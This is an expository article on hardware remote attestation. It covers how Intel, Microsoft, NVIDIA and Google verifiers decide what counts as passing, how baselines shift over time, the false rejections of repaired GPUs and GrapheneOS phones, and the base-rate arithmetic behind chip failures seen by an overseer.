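The word "overall" in a composite token can mislead, because NVIDIA's overall result covers only the GPUs. In Intel's sample token, x-nvidia-overall-att-result is true, but the processor section gives the patch status as "OutOfDate" and lists six security advisories. Intel's simplest example policy for several GPUs tests only the NVIDIA claim. A company that copied that policy without adding rules for the processor would release its model to the machine in the sample.

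Two passing results also don't show that the processor and GPU are connected to each other. An attacker might combine genuine evidence from a processor in one building with genuine evidence from a GPU in another. To rule this out, the relying party needs proof that the GPU in the report is the one on the other end of the VM's encrypted channel.

### A draft common format

Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA (2026) propose a common format for composite results in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*. The format lets the verifier state whether the parts are bound together. The IETF's page lists the 21 May version as an individual draft, which means that no IETF working group has adopted it. A newer version, published on 19 July, is still a work in progress and expires on 20 January 2027 unless they renew it.

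The draft covers an Intel confidential VM in Azure with one or more NVIDIA GPUs. It is meant to let a relying party use several verifiers without interpreting a different format from each. It builds on *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026), which describes a more general format from an IETF working group. In both formats, the token has a section for each component. Each section can contain a trustworthiness vector, which is a short list of grades for up to eight aspects of the component, including its identity, configuration, executable code and hardware.

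Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*, define the grades. Each is a whole number between −128 and 127, and it falls into one of four tiers:

| Tier | Standard values | Verifiers' own values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0, 1 | – | The verifier makes no assertion, because the evidence was insufficient or unfamiliar or the verifier malfunctioned |
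| Affirming | 2 to 31 | −2 to −32 | The verifier supports this aspect |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | −33 to −96 | The verifier has a concern |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | −97 to −128 | The verifier considers the component untrustworthy in this respect |

Voit and colleagues keep the list short by including only grades that could lead a relying party to a different decision. They argue that without this limit, verifiers would append raw data that few relying parties could interpret. As in property attestation, the verifier handles the complexity.

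The aggregate status then follows from a worst-case rule. Fossati and colleagues require that

overall status ≤ worst component's status, and component's status ≤ worst grade in its vector

For example, if a processor scores 2 for everything and a GPU scores 2 for hardware but 96 for executable code, both the GPU and the whole machine are contraindicated. The latest draft by Kostal and colleagues still has a drafting note here, with the minimum across components as the "current preference".

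The draft also says that the relying party should release its secrets only when the verifier has established that every component is trusted and cryptographically bound to the others. A field records whether that binding is "true", "false" or "unknown". The draft does not allow partial trust, such as using seven GPUs out of eight after one has failed.

The rule assumes that the machine's components stay the same after deployment, so the operator has to prevent anyone from plugging in another GPU. It also assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data directly with each other over fast links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. GPUs that train a large model together exchange data constantly, usually over such links, so the current draft doesn't fit an ordinary training cluster. It suits the company's model if each GPU can work on its own.

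The "purpose" claim, ear_nvidia_purpose, records the context of an attestation so that a relying party can reject a result intended for a different context. A GPU can answer attestation requests through a management channel, for someone checking the data centre's equipment, or through the VM in one of several confidential modes. Even a genuine result from an equipment check doesn't show that the GPU is protecting a customer's data. In the draft's sample token, the value is "CC-Bounce-Buffer", named after the staging area through which a processor and GPU pass encrypted data. The claim does not describe the GPU's work, so nobody could use it to tell training from ordinary use.

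The same sample shows how much an aggregate status can hide. In the July version from Kostal and colleagues, the overall status and the status of every component are "affirming", the best tier. Yet the processor's section gives its patch status as "OutOfDate" and lists two security advisories. The GPU's section lists items for which the verifier found no reference values, including the chip's fuses (settings that the manufacturer burns in permanently) and some of its firmware, but the GPU's hardware and executable code still get a 2.

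This token is an illustration with placeholder values, and it even names two different models for the one GPU, so it doesn't predict how any real verifier will behave. It does follow the worst-case rule, but that rule covers only the grades the verifier assigns, not how the verifier turns "OutOfDate" or a missing reference value into a grade. The vector can also be incomplete. Fossati and colleagues give an example in which a component is "affirming" based on its identity alone, because the verifier may not have reference values for its code, and they leave the relying party to complete the assessment.

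The format also doesn't keep a machine's configuration secret. A token can include version numbers, hashes, a number that identifies the physical machine, and the original evidence. For a confidential check, the verifier would have to leave most of this out. Fossati and colleagues allow the requester to drop even the vector and keep only the status, but they advise against it because it lowers the quality of the result.

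*An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026), a separate draft from September, covers evidence rather than results. It proposes that one lead component, such as a server's main security chip, should sign a single bundle containing its own measurements and hashes of the other components' evidence. The verifier would then receive the parts already linked.

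### Verifiers that run in enclaves

All of these verdicts depend on a service that the relying party cannot inspect. A dishonest administrator or an intruder could make it sign "true" for anything. The vendors respond by running the verifier inside a TEE and letting customers attest the verifier.

Microsoft runs the critical parts of Azure Attestation in an SGX enclave. These parts validate quotes, evaluate policies, and generate and sign tokens. A relying party can check this in four steps:

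1. Verify the token's signature using the service's signing certificate.
2. Extract the SGX quote that the certificate contains, and validate it.
3. Confirm that the quote includes a hash of the key that signed the token, which ties the key to the enclave.
4. Compare the enclave's code-signing identity with the value that Microsoft supplies on request.

The last step gives limited assurance because the value Microsoft supplies is a hash of the code signer's public key, not of the code itself. It shows that Microsoft approved the program, but it would stay the same if Microsoft signed a different program with the same key. Microsoft gives two months' notice before changing its signing key, then accepts both the old and new identities for a month. A customer who misses the change will start rejecting valid tokens.

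Intel's equivalent, Faithful Verification, lets a customer submit a token after it has been issued and receive an audit report with cryptographic evidence about the services that produced it. The report shows that each service ran in an SGX enclave and that its measurement and signature matched Intel's policy at the time. This is more specific than Microsoft's check because it covers the code's measurement as well as its signer. NVIDIA says its service also runs in an attested enclave, but doesn't explain in its introduction to the service how a customer could confirm that.

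The audit would expose an Intel employee who secretly altered the verifier to approve one particular server, because the altered code would have a different measurement. But if Intel itself released a version with an overly lenient rule, the measurement would match Intel's policy and the audit would report no problem. Microsoft describes its aim as keeping itself "operationally" out of the trusted computing base. That qualifier is accurate, because the enclave limits what Microsoft's operators can do but Microsoft still writes the enclave's code.

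The enclave also cannot check whether the reference values supplied from outside are correct. The tokens help a little by recording which edition of Intel's reference data the verifier used, so an auditor can repeat the comparison later. The chain of checks also has to end somewhere, and for Azure Attestation and Intel Trust Authority it ends with SGX, so a customer who doubts Intel's hardware cannot resolve that doubt with a quote from that hardware.

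### Who supplies what

| Service | Evidence | Reference values | Policy | Signature on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Attestation | The processor (Intel or AMD) or a TPM | Intel's patch data for SGX, which Microsoft caches; the customer's expected values for its own code | Microsoft's baseline, plus the customer's optional policy | Microsoft |
| Intel Trust Authority | The processor or a TPM | Intel for its processors; the cloud provider or customer for VM software | The customer's optional policies | Intel |
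| NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service | The GPU, through its driver | NVIDIA's manifests | NVIDIA for the overall result; customers can apply their own rules to the detailed claims | NVIDIA |
| Composite attestation through Intel | The processor and up to eight GPUs | Intel and the cloud provider or customer for the VM; NVIDIA for the GPUs | NVIDIA for the GPU result; the customer's optional policies for the whole | Intel, on a token that includes NVIDIA's result |

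## Who decides what counts as passing

The sample tokens from Intel and from Kostal and colleagues both gave the processor's patch status as "OutOfDate". That is one of six statuses that compare a machine's trusted computing base (TCB), meaning the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for its security to hold, with a baseline that Intel publishes. Intel defines them as follows:

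| Status | Latest patches installed? | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | Yes | Nothing |
| SWHardeningNeeded | Yes | Change the software inside the TEE |
| ConfigurationNeeded | Yes | Change a hardware setting |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Yes | Both of these |
| OutOfDate | No | Install the patches |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | No | Install the patches and change a hardware setting |

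The first four statuses all describe a fully patched machine, but Intel calls only one of them "UpToDate". For several past vulnerabilities, Intel gives a patched server "ConfigurationNeeded" if its owner has left on hyper-threading, which lets one processor core run two streams of instructions. "SWHardeningNeeded" can be impossible to clear, because a verifier can't tell from Intel's data whether the program in an enclave includes the recommended changes. The status therefore stays the same even if the program's author has made them. A relying party that insists on "UpToDate" will turn away some machines whose owners have done everything Intel asked.

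A server is often "OutOfDate" for an ordinary reason. When Intel learns of a vulnerability in the TCB, it publishes a fix and usually raises the baseline to require it. Intel calls this a TCB recovery and aims for two a year, according to its *Infrastructure Setup*. A cloud company may then have to update the start-up firmware on every affected server, reboot it, register it with Intel again and fetch new certificates. Intel Trust Authority applies the new baseline as soon as Intel publishes it, so a server can go from "UpToDate" to "OutOfDate" within a day without any change to its code. Intel describes a status other than "UpToDate" as "relatively common" after a recent recovery, and says that relying parties may need to accept older machines, within limits, to keep their businesses running.

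Changes to the baseline can also help a machine. Each machine has a TCB date, the date Intel published the patch level the machine has reached. If a recovery requires no changes to a type of processor, Intel recertifies the existing patches under the new date, so the machine's TCB date becomes more recent without any update to the machine.

### Several baselines at once

Anyone who runs their own verifier for Intel processors needs Intel's reference data, which comes in two editions. In *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel explains that the "early" edition includes a recovery as soon as Intel publishes the data for it, and the "standard" edition includes it 12 months later. A verifier that doesn't specify an edition gets the standard one.

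According to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, recovery 20 entered the early edition on 12 August 2025 and the standard edition on 12 August 2026. Recovery 21, which applies only to TDX, entered the early edition on 10 February 2026 and is due in the standard edition on 10 February 2027. On 1 September 2026, a TDX server that had the patches for recovery 20 but still needed those for 21 would have been "UpToDate" under the standard edition and "OutOfDate" under the early edition. Intel had signed both editions, and both were valid.

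Until spring 2025, a verifier could not reliably tell whether someone had given it an old edition of Intel's data. Beekman (2025), in *Act now*, says this mattered little while the valid editions were at most six weeks apart. Intel then kept an outdated edition valid for up to six months after its March 2024 recovery and for 12 months after its November 2024 recovery. A cloud company could supply the old edition and put off a patch for a year without its customers noticing. Intel numbers its recoveries in sequence. In April 2025 it began publishing a signed list of the current numbers, so a verifier can now check how far behind its data is. Beekman works for Fortanix, which sells products in this field, but Scott_R_Intel describes the 12-month gap and the new list the same way.

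Microsoft chooses the default baseline for SGX enclaves in Azure. Its Trusted Hardware Identity Management service fetches and stores Intel's data and sets which version Azure Attestation uses. In September 2025, Microsoft's *Custom TCB baseline enforcement for SGX attestation (preview)* still listed number 10, from November 2020, as the default. Customers could select later baselines up to number 15, from February 2023. Intel had reached number 20 in August 2025. The default was almost five years old, and the strictest option was more than two and a half years old.

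Microsoft says in *Trusted Hardware Identity Management* that the lag prevents attestation failures for customers who need more time to update their software, and that it does not want to force an update on them when they have other work to do. Customers can set a stricter baseline, although those who use Azure's shared attestation service must first create their own instance of it. Customers can also choose a baseline older than Intel's latest until they finish updating.

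The default may have changed since. In April 2026, Microsoft still named the same service as the source of the baseline but did not give a number, which customers can look up in the Azure portal. The default may also depend on the processor. Malepati (2024), in *Expired SGX Attestation Collateral from Azure THIM*, asked why Azure's data was more than a year old. A reply citing an internal team gave the minimum for that type of processor as number 14 and Intel's latest as number 16, although Intel dates recovery 17 to February 2024.

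Because of these choices, one processor can pass at one verifier and fail at another. Suppose an SGX server in Azure has version 2.13.3 of Intel's platform software for Linux. Microsoft's baseline 10 requires version 2.9 or later, baselines 11 and 12 require 2.13.3, and baselines 13 to 15 require 2.17. The server passes under baseline 10 but fails once a customer selects baseline 13. If any later recovery affected its processor, Intel Trust Authority would also report it as "OutOfDate".

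Microsoft's caution makes sense for customers who would otherwise suffer an outage, but it is dangerous for anyone who takes "meets the Azure baseline" to mean "has recent patches". Old data also does not always prevent failures, because some verification software rejects expired data. Curtis (2025), in *Azure THIM has expired*, reported that services could not start for this reason while Azure was still supplying data from 2023, though this is a single forum post without a reply.

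### One machine under three policies

A relying party can set its own standard for passing by checking the status and date that the verifier reports. For example, a company might rent a TDX server with a TCB date of 10 February 2026. On 11 August, Intel (2026) disclosed three flaws in the TDX module, the software that manages confidential VMs on its processors, and announced fixes. If Intel raised the baseline that day and the cloud provider had still not installed the fixes in October, the server's status would be "OutOfDate" on both 1 September and 1 October.

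The result would depend on which of three policies from Intel's guide the company had adopted:

| Policy | 1 September 2026 | 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status must be "UpToDate" | Fail | Fail |
| TCB date must be 15 February 2023 or later | Pass | Pass |
| Seven-month grace policy | Pass | Fail |

The grace policy accepts a machine if

status is one of the four fully patched ones OR TCB date + 7 months > now

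Seven months after 10 February is 10 September, so the server passes on the first date and fails on the second. It runs the same code on both. (A comment in Intel's sample code states that both conditions must hold, in which case the server would fail on 1 September too. The code itself accepts either, and so does Intel's description of it.)

Seven months sounds generous, but the period starts at the server's TCB date, not on the day the server goes out of date. The cloud company has

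grace remaining = 7 months − time between the two recoveries

In this example it has 30 days, from 11 August to 10 September. Recoveries 19 and 20 were three months apart, so the same policy would have allowed about four months after recovery 20. If Intel went eight months without a recovery, the policy would allow no grace period. A company that wants to give its supplier a fixed period to install patches would have to count that period from the date of the new baseline.

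The minimum-date policy has the opposite weakness, because it never gets stricter unless someone edits it. In October 2026 it would still accept a server that had missed every patch for three and a half years.

The company's choice should depend on which attackers it fears. An attacker needs privileged control of the server's system software to exploit the flaws that Intel disclosed in August, and Intel rates such attacks as highly complex, which rules out most outsiders. But a dishonest employee of the cloud provider could have that control, and keeping such people out is the reason for using a TEE. Even a 30-day grace period is a real concession for a customer worried about those employees, while a customer worried mainly about other tenants might accept a longer one.

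### Corrections and retirements

Intel sometimes sets the wrong requirements for passing. The new data it released for recovery 19 in mid-May 2025 was, in its own word, "over-enforcing" the upgrade requirements. To get the best status, owners of some processors had to install a firmware update that included new microcode, the low-level code inside the processor, when loading the microcode from the operating system should have been enough. *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* announced a correction for 8 August that covered three processor families, with others to follow.

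For almost three months, an owner could install an adequate fix and still be denied the best status by any verifier using the newest data. A verifier using the standard edition would not have applied recovery 19 during that time, so the same delay that lets some owners postpone patches for a year protected others from Intel's mistake. Even after the correction, owners had to obtain new certificates and refresh their stored copies of Intel's data before the result could change.

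A vendor's decision to end support can also change a verdict. Once a processor reaches the end of its servicing lifetime, Intel stops assessing it for vulnerabilities and issuing updates. From the next recovery onwards, the processor cannot get a positive result under Intel's newest data. This is a sensible precaution, but the owner cannot patch the processor to restore a positive result, and the negative result doesn't show that anyone has found a new flaw.

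### Google changes what "strong" means

Google made a much larger change in May 2025, when it moved every app that uses Play Integrity to new definitions. It had announced them in December 2024 and published these estimates of their effect:

| Response | New requirement | Estimated decrease |
|---|---|---|
| Strong label | Security update in the last year | 14.5% |
| Device label | Hardware-backed proof of a verified start-up | 0.4% |
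| Basic label | Working key attestation | 0.4% |
| App licensed to the user | Google Play installed or updated the app | 2.5% |
| Most optional fields and labels | Google Play installed or updated the app | 7% |

The licensing change applied to Android 6 and later, and the others to Android 13 and later. Google based the figures on averages, so the effect on a particular app could have been larger or smaller. Google doesn't say whether the figures are percentages of the previous responses or percentage points. If 80 of every 100 checks had returned the strong label before, about 68 would still do so if the figures are percentages of the previous responses, and about 66 if they are percentage points.

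These changes in responses don't show how often the old definition was wrong or whether the new one is wrong less often. The phones that lost the strong label had old patches, but Google hasn't published how many of them attackers had compromised, or how many compromised phones kept the label. The small decrease in device labels doesn't measure accuracy either. Google expected little change because it already used hardware-backed signals on these phones.

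The figures show how many verdicts a vendor can change while the devices stay the same. For example, an Android 14 phone with a locked bootloader, last patched in March 2024, could get the strong label in April 2025 but not in June.

On Android 13 and later, Google made hardware-backed proof a condition of the ordinary device label. That would have made the "strong" label redundant, so Google also required recent patches for it. On Android 12 and earlier, where Google has only partly used hardware-backed signals, "strong" still means hardware-backed proof without the patch requirement.

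Google published sample code for developers who wanted to keep that meaning on all phones. The code checks for the strong label if the phone runs Android 12 or earlier, and for the device label otherwise. This restores a consistent test, as long as the developer also requests the Android version.

The new installation rule had a side effect unrelated to security or patches. Companies often set up employees' phones by scanning a QR code or through an automatic process called zero-touch enrolment. Google Play might then not recognise that it had installed the company's management app, and the app would stop receiving verdicts, according to Android Enterprise's *Google Play Integrity API behavioral changes*. Google has since changed its policy so that verified management apps count as installed by Google Play, however the company enrolled the phone.

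### Why Intune waited until September

Many companies see Google's labels only through another service, such as Microsoft Intune, which companies use to manage employees' phones. An Intune administrator can require "strong integrity" before a phone can open work apps. If Intune had adopted Google's new definition immediately, companies with that rule could have locked out employees whose phones had passed the day before.

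Microsoft therefore adjusted Intune to follow Google's advice on backward compatibility, presumably by accepting the device label on newer phones as Google's sample code does. In July, Bennett (2025) wrote in *Changes to Google Play strong integrity for Android 13 or above* that Intune would enforce the new requirement by 30 September 2025. The delay was meant to minimise the impact and gave administrators time to find the phones that would fail. Bennett suggested adding a separate rule on the minimum patch date that would mark phones as non-compliant only after 90 days, so that employees could update first.

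For over four months, "strong integrity" therefore had two meanings on the same phone. Google would withhold the strong label from an Android 14 phone with a locked bootloader but two-year-old patches, while Intune would still treat the phone as meeting the requirement. Google wrote the definition and Microsoft chose when to apply it, but even after September, a phone that failed would lose access only if the employer had set its policy to block.

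Bennett's suggested rule has the same weakness as Intel's minimum-date policy. Administrators have to enter a fixed date, and Intune had no setting for "within the last 12 months". An administrator who entered August 2025 and forgot about it would still be accepting phones with two-year-old patches in August 2027.

### What a verdict has to record

Suppose an auditor finds an entry in a company's records from June 2025 that reads "strong integrity: pass" for an Android 14 phone. If the verdict came directly from Google, the phone had a security update from the preceding 12 months. If it came from Intune, the phone may have had only a locked bootloader and a certified system. The auditor needs to know both who issued the verdict and when, because Google defined "strong integrity" differently in April 2025.

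The issuer and date are still not enough when one verifier applies several baselines on the same day. Two of Azure's customers could each have received a valid SGX token in September 2025, one under baseline 10 and the other under baseline 15. The verdict has to identify the version of the criterion as well. If the relying party has added its own policy, such as a grace period, its records need the version of that policy too. A useful entry for the server in the earlier example might read: "passed seven-month grace policy, version 3, using Intel's early data, number 21, on 1 September 2026", followed by the verifier's name and signature. (The number would be higher if Intel had raised the baseline in August, as the example assumed.)

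Existing services supply some of the information needed to interpret an old verdict. Intel numbers its baselines, and Azure's tokens include a hash of the customer's policy. A Play Integrity verdict includes the time of the request but no version number for the label definitions. The reader therefore has to know that the definitions changed in May 2025, and also needs the phone's Android version, which the developer may not have requested.

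Even a version number can be ambiguous. When Intel corrected its data for recovery 19, it appears to have kept the number 19, so a verdict from June 2025 and one from late August could carry the same number but be based on different requirements. A hash of the exact reference data would distinguish them, if someone had kept copies of both versions for comparison.

Recording the criterion gives up some secrecy. "UpToDate under number 21" reveals that the machine has at least the patches for recovery 21, while "UpToDate" alone reveals little to a reader who doesn't know the baseline.

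## Sound devices that fail

A server that becomes "OutOfDate" when Intel raises its baseline does lack a patch. Other devices fail even though they lack nothing that the relying party cares about. Sometimes the verifier's reference values are wrong or incomplete, and the vendor can fix the problem by publishing better ones. In other cases, the verifier applies its criterion correctly, but the criterion is a poor proxy for what the relying party wants to know, so better reference values don't help.

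### Repaired GPUs

NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, reach their memory through several channels. If one channel develops a fault, the GPU can still work normally without it. NVIDIA therefore introduced a repair for certain Hopper GPUs that customers would otherwise send back. The repair takes place during the diagnostics that precede a return, and it permanently turns off the faulty channel by blowing fuses in the chip.

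According to NVIDIA, the repair also changes the measurements that attestation relies on, and drivers earlier than r550.127.05 do not recognise the change as legitimate. The verifier therefore reported a mismatch, as it would for a GPU with altered firmware, although nobody had tampered with these GPUs. The mismatch arose even though NVIDIA had both deliberately made the change and supplied the reference values.

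NVIDIA's advisory lists five affected drivers, from 550.54.14 to 550.113. Its title gives the range as r550.0 to r550.90.12, which omits 550.113, so a customer with that driver who read only the title would look for another cause. The remedy is to upgrade to r550.127.05 or later. NVIDIA doesn't explain why a new driver helps, but it publishes a separate manifest of reference values for each driver version, and the newer manifest presumably allows for the repair. A company whose key-release policy names an exact driver version would also have to change that policy.

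For failures that occur before the upgrade, NVIDIA tells customers to show the advisory to their security teams, to confirm that the cause is a known hardware change and not a breach. The advisory shows only that an innocent explanation exists. A GPU with malicious firmware and an old driver would produce the same kind of error, so the advisory can't confirm the cause for any particular GPU. A careful security team would ask for the GPU's repair record and rerun the check with the new driver. If the GPU then passes, the repair probably explains the earlier failure. If it fails again, the team has to look for another cause.

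NVIDIA has not said how many GPUs it repaired in this way or how many of them failed.

### Missing manifests and certificate problems

The general advice for a mismatch is harsher than the advice for repaired GPUs. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users to reset the GPU, reload the driver and try again, then stop using the device if the mismatch remains. A longer version of the guide, for NVIDIA's Python software, adds that they should find a replacement that passes. A customer who followed this advice with a repaired GPU and one of the five drivers would have given up a working GPU, the waste that NVIDIA introduced the repair to prevent.

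A mismatch is only one of the ways to fail. The two guides describe several others, some of which reveal nothing about the GPU's condition:

| Problem | What it shows about the GPU | NVIDIA's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier finds no manifest for the driver or VBIOS version | Nothing, since there is nothing to compare | Check the connection and use a supported version |
| Manifest's certificate has expired | Nothing | Move to a version with a valid certificate |
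| GPU's own certificate has expired | Nothing about its code | Find a replacement |
| NVIDIA has revoked a certificate in the GPU's chain | NVIDIA no longer trusts a key that vouches for it | Stop using it and get a replacement |
| Driver and VBIOS manifests both give an active value for the same record | Nothing, since the fault is in NVIDIA's files | Try other versions and tell NVIDIA |
| Verifier does not recognise the GPU's architecture | Perhaps only that the GPU is newer than the verifier | Check compatibility and update the software |

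GPU certificates should rarely expire, since the one in Intel's sample token is valid until the year 9999. Manifest certificates expire much sooner, so an unchanged machine can start to fail attestation on a known date.

NVIDIA's attestation service has 38 error codes for these and similar problems. When it can't complete a check, it returns one of the codes with an empty claim. A key store that treats an empty claim as a failure will respond to a file missing from NVIDIA's server (code 5009) as it would to a revoked certificate (code 5002). If it also read the code, it could retry after the first and investigate the second. Reading the code matters even more for an overseer, who might otherwise record a gap in NVIDIA's data as a violation by the chip's owner.

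### Pixels that lost their certification

Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether the fault lies in the device or in the vendor's data. In February 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) collected reports from owners of Pixel 4, 4 XL and 4a phones that had suddenly failed every Play Integrity check. The phones were listed as "not certified" in Google's app store, and Google Wallet stopped making contactless payments. The owners said they had never modified the phones and that the bootloaders were locked. Resetting the phones and reinstalling Google's software did not help.

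The owners got conflicting explanations. A Google support supervisor reportedly told one of them that a bug affected 17,000 users of older Pixels and that Google had no way to fix it. A product expert on Google's support forum alleged that Google had found severe security problems in the Pixel 4 range and revoked its trust in the phones' keys. PiunikaWeb also points to the May 2025 change that tied the strong label to recent patches. These phones no longer receive updates, so that change can explain a missing strong label, but it can't explain a lost certification, because the device label has no limit on software age. Some owners of the older Pixel 3 said their phones still passed.

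The failures were correct if attackers could extract the keys, because Google was then right to stop trusting them, but they were false rejections if the cause was a bug. None of these explanations came from an official announcement, and the only reason given in Google Wallet was that the phone did not meet security requirements.

In September 2022, Google Wallet showed some users a misleading message that their phones were rooted or ran uncertified software. Android Authority's *An error is preventing some people from using Google Wallet* (2022) suggested that Google's safety system might be at fault.

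### GrapheneOS and the apps that reject it

GrapheneOS is an alternative operating system for Pixel phones, built from Android's open-source code with extra security and privacy protections. It supports a locked bootloader, and the phone checks at start-up that GrapheneOS's developers signed the system. But the project does not license Google's apps, and Google has not certified the system. A GrapheneOS phone can therefore earn Play Integrity's basic label but not the device label, so by default a bank sees no label. Google's reference values are correct in that the system is uncertified, and the dispute is over whether that matters.

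In 2026, GrapheneOS users lost access to several apps. The causes differ because some apps use Google's verdict and others run their own checks.

Volkswagen's case is the clearest. *Volkswagen blocks custom Android ROM users from VW application* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a July report by the German news site heise online that drivers with alternative systems could no longer use their phones to check a car's remaining range, book a service, or control its charging and air conditioning. Volkswagen told heise online that drivers should not expect a solution soon but that it was looking into the matter. It was blunter with a customer whose Pixel 10 Pro XL had a locked bootloader and no root access. In a reply the customer posted in *Volkswagen app*, a thread on GrapheneOS's forum, Volkswagen said that logging in required Play Protect and Play Integrity and that it had no plans to admit uncertified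 systems.

The anoni.net community reported in *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) that the app had intermittently blocked Wero payments on GrapheneOS since an update in mid-October, though it still opened and showed accounts. Wero is a European payment system due to replace iDEAL, a common way to pay in Dutch online shops, by the end of 2027. ASN had made no announcement by 8 November, so the evidence comes from users and from replies they posted. One user with LineageOS, another uncertified system, passed the check for the basic label but failed the one for the device label, and only Wero transfers stopped working. That suggests that Wero payments in this app need the device label, though it is a single case. Users also said that the apps of two other banks, Triodos and N26, could make Wero payments on GrapheneOS. If they are right, Wero itself doesn't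 impose the requirement on every bank.

Google Wallet also rejects GrapheneOS. *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that in late November the GrapheneOS project accused Google of running a "phony security check" that admits phones missing more than ten years of patches. That figure is too high for contactless payments, which need Android 9 or later according to Google's *Fix problems with tap to pay transactions*. Android 9 dates from 2018, so a phone can be at most about eight years behind, which is still a long time for a payment app to allow.

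The dispute with Revolut, an online bank, seems to involve a different check. *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut* (Horne, 2026) reported in August that some GrapheneOS users could not log in. The GrapheneOS project says Revolut looks specifically for signs of its system. When Revolut first blocked the system in January 2025, the project said the app was looking for the name "grapheneos" in the system's build information. The project changed the name, and users could log in again. Changing the name could not have earned those phones a device label from Google, so the app must have been making its own check.

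In August, GrapheneOS suggested installing Revolut from Google Play with a spare Google account. That cannot earn a GrapheneOS phone the device label either, so if it works, it is more evidence that Revolut is probably checking where the app came from. CyberInsider's *GrapheneOS says Revolut is blocking its users over Google Play checks* adds that the project was planning a more secure solution for apps that verify their installation source. Revolut did not comment on the allegations when Horne asked.

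Apps' own checks can also produce false results. In *Kia Connect the new app do not work*, a GrapheneOS user reported that the carmaker Kia's app showed the phone's bootloader as open when it was locked. Rabobank, another Dutch bank, told a reviewer that GrapheneOS did not meet its security requirements. A user in *Rabobank app no longer working on GrapheneOS* then got the app to start by installing it from an unofficial store client that identified itself as a Pixel 9. Since a false model name was enough to pass Rabobank's check, the check probably does not depend on a verdict signed by Google.

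Governments have made similar choices. According to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026), the Android app for the European Union's Digital Identity Wallet requires a Play Integrity check. Users asked its developers in February 2025 to drop the requirement because it shut them out of their digital documents. The EU's age-verification app drew the same criticism that July. People can't get identity documents from another government as easily as they can switch banks.

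### The arguments over certification

Google says Play Integrity doesn't block anyone, because developers decide what to do with a verdict. That is accurate for Volkswagen and the banks, but in the case of Google Wallet, Google also decides how to act on a failed check. Google also says it can't give assurances about the security of a phone that has only the basic label. Such a phone may be secure without Google knowing it. On its support page for Wallet, however, Google says the app does not run on phones with alternative systems "due to security risks".

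The companies' reasons are short and general. According to replies its customers posted, ASN says that alternative systems bypass or replace the built-in protections of mainstream ones, so iDEAL | Wero can't guarantee that transactions are secure. ASN also says it is looking into whether it could support such systems in future. Revolut requires the latest updates, a locked bootloader, no root access, the official app from a trusted store, and certified firmware. A GrapheneOS phone can meet all of these requirements except certified firmware.

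GrapheneOS's proposal is that apps use Android's key attestation directly. In GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide*, the check works roughly like this:

1. The bank's server follows the certificates from the phone to Google's root and confirms that Google has not revoked any of the keys.
2. It confirms that the attestation record is in the right certificate, because an attacker could add a false record by extending a genuine chain.
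3. If the record gives the start-up state as "Verified", the phone runs its manufacturer's system and the server accepts it.
4. If the state is "SelfSigned", the phone has verified a different system. The server accepts it only if the fingerprint of the key that verified it is on GrapheneOS's published list.

The list has 21 fingerprints, one for each supported model. GrapheneOS signs the list, dates it so that nobody can substitute an old copy unnoticed, and includes only models that still get full security updates. The bank has to update its copy as new models appear.

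The European Payments Initiative (EPI), which operates Wero, told a user in a letter that this would not be enough. According to the anoni.net community's account of the letter, EPI believes that key attestation can show that a key came from secure hardware but can't verify the app or the running operating system. GrapheneOS maintains that key attestation can verify both. The community did not check which side was right.

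The Android documentation mostly supports GrapheneOS on the operating system, because the attestation record identifies the system that started. The record can't show that the system is still intact, but Play Integrity's labels depend on the same record and have the same limitation. The certificate does include the app's identity and signing key, but a bank can rely on those only if it trusts the operating system that supplied them, so it has to check the system first.

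EPI's fraud models give it a better argument. Play Integrity can also report whether the user got the app from Google Play, whether risky apps are running, and whether the device has made unusually many requests, while key attestation reports none of this. If EPI's models need those signals, proof of a GrapheneOS phone's operating system would not be enough, because the models would still lack Google's information about the apps and the account.

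GrapheneOS goes too far when it says that no security or fraud concern could justify a ban. A bank that accepted its list would be trusting GrapheneOS's developers as another provider of reference values, and would face the same decision for every other alternative system. The project also says GrapheneOS is far more secure than anything Google permits, but that is its own assessment, and a bank might reasonably want someone else's. Its narrower complaint does follow from Google's published definitions. An Android 12 phone last patched in 2022 can earn the strong label, while a GrapheneOS phone patched last week gets only the basic one, which is the wrong order for a bank worried about known vulnerabilities.

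If ASN wants to support only systems that have passed Google's tests, these phones should fail the check. But in its replies ASN cites the security of transactions, and certification serves that aim less well.

### How many failing devices are unsound

A verifier can be quite accurate and still be wrong about most of the devices it fails. Suppose that an overseer checks 100,000 AI chips, of which 100 are unsound. The check catches 95% of the unsound chips and wrongly fails 0.5% of the others. These numbers are assumptions chosen for the arithmetic:

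- Unsound chips that fail: 95% of 100 = 95
- Sound chips that fail: 0.5% of 99,900 ≈ 500
- All chips that fail: about 595

Only 95 of the 595, or 16%, are unsound. An overseer who treated every failure as a violation would be wrong five times out of six. In general, if p is the proportion of chips that are unsound, d the proportion of those that the check catches, and f the proportion of sound chips that it wrongly fails, then

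share of failures that are unsound = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The result depends heavily on p and f, as these variations with d fixed at 95% show:

| Unsound chips in 100,000 | Sound chips wrongly failed | Chips that fail | Share of failures that are unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 595 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 145 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 1,445 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 509 | 2% |

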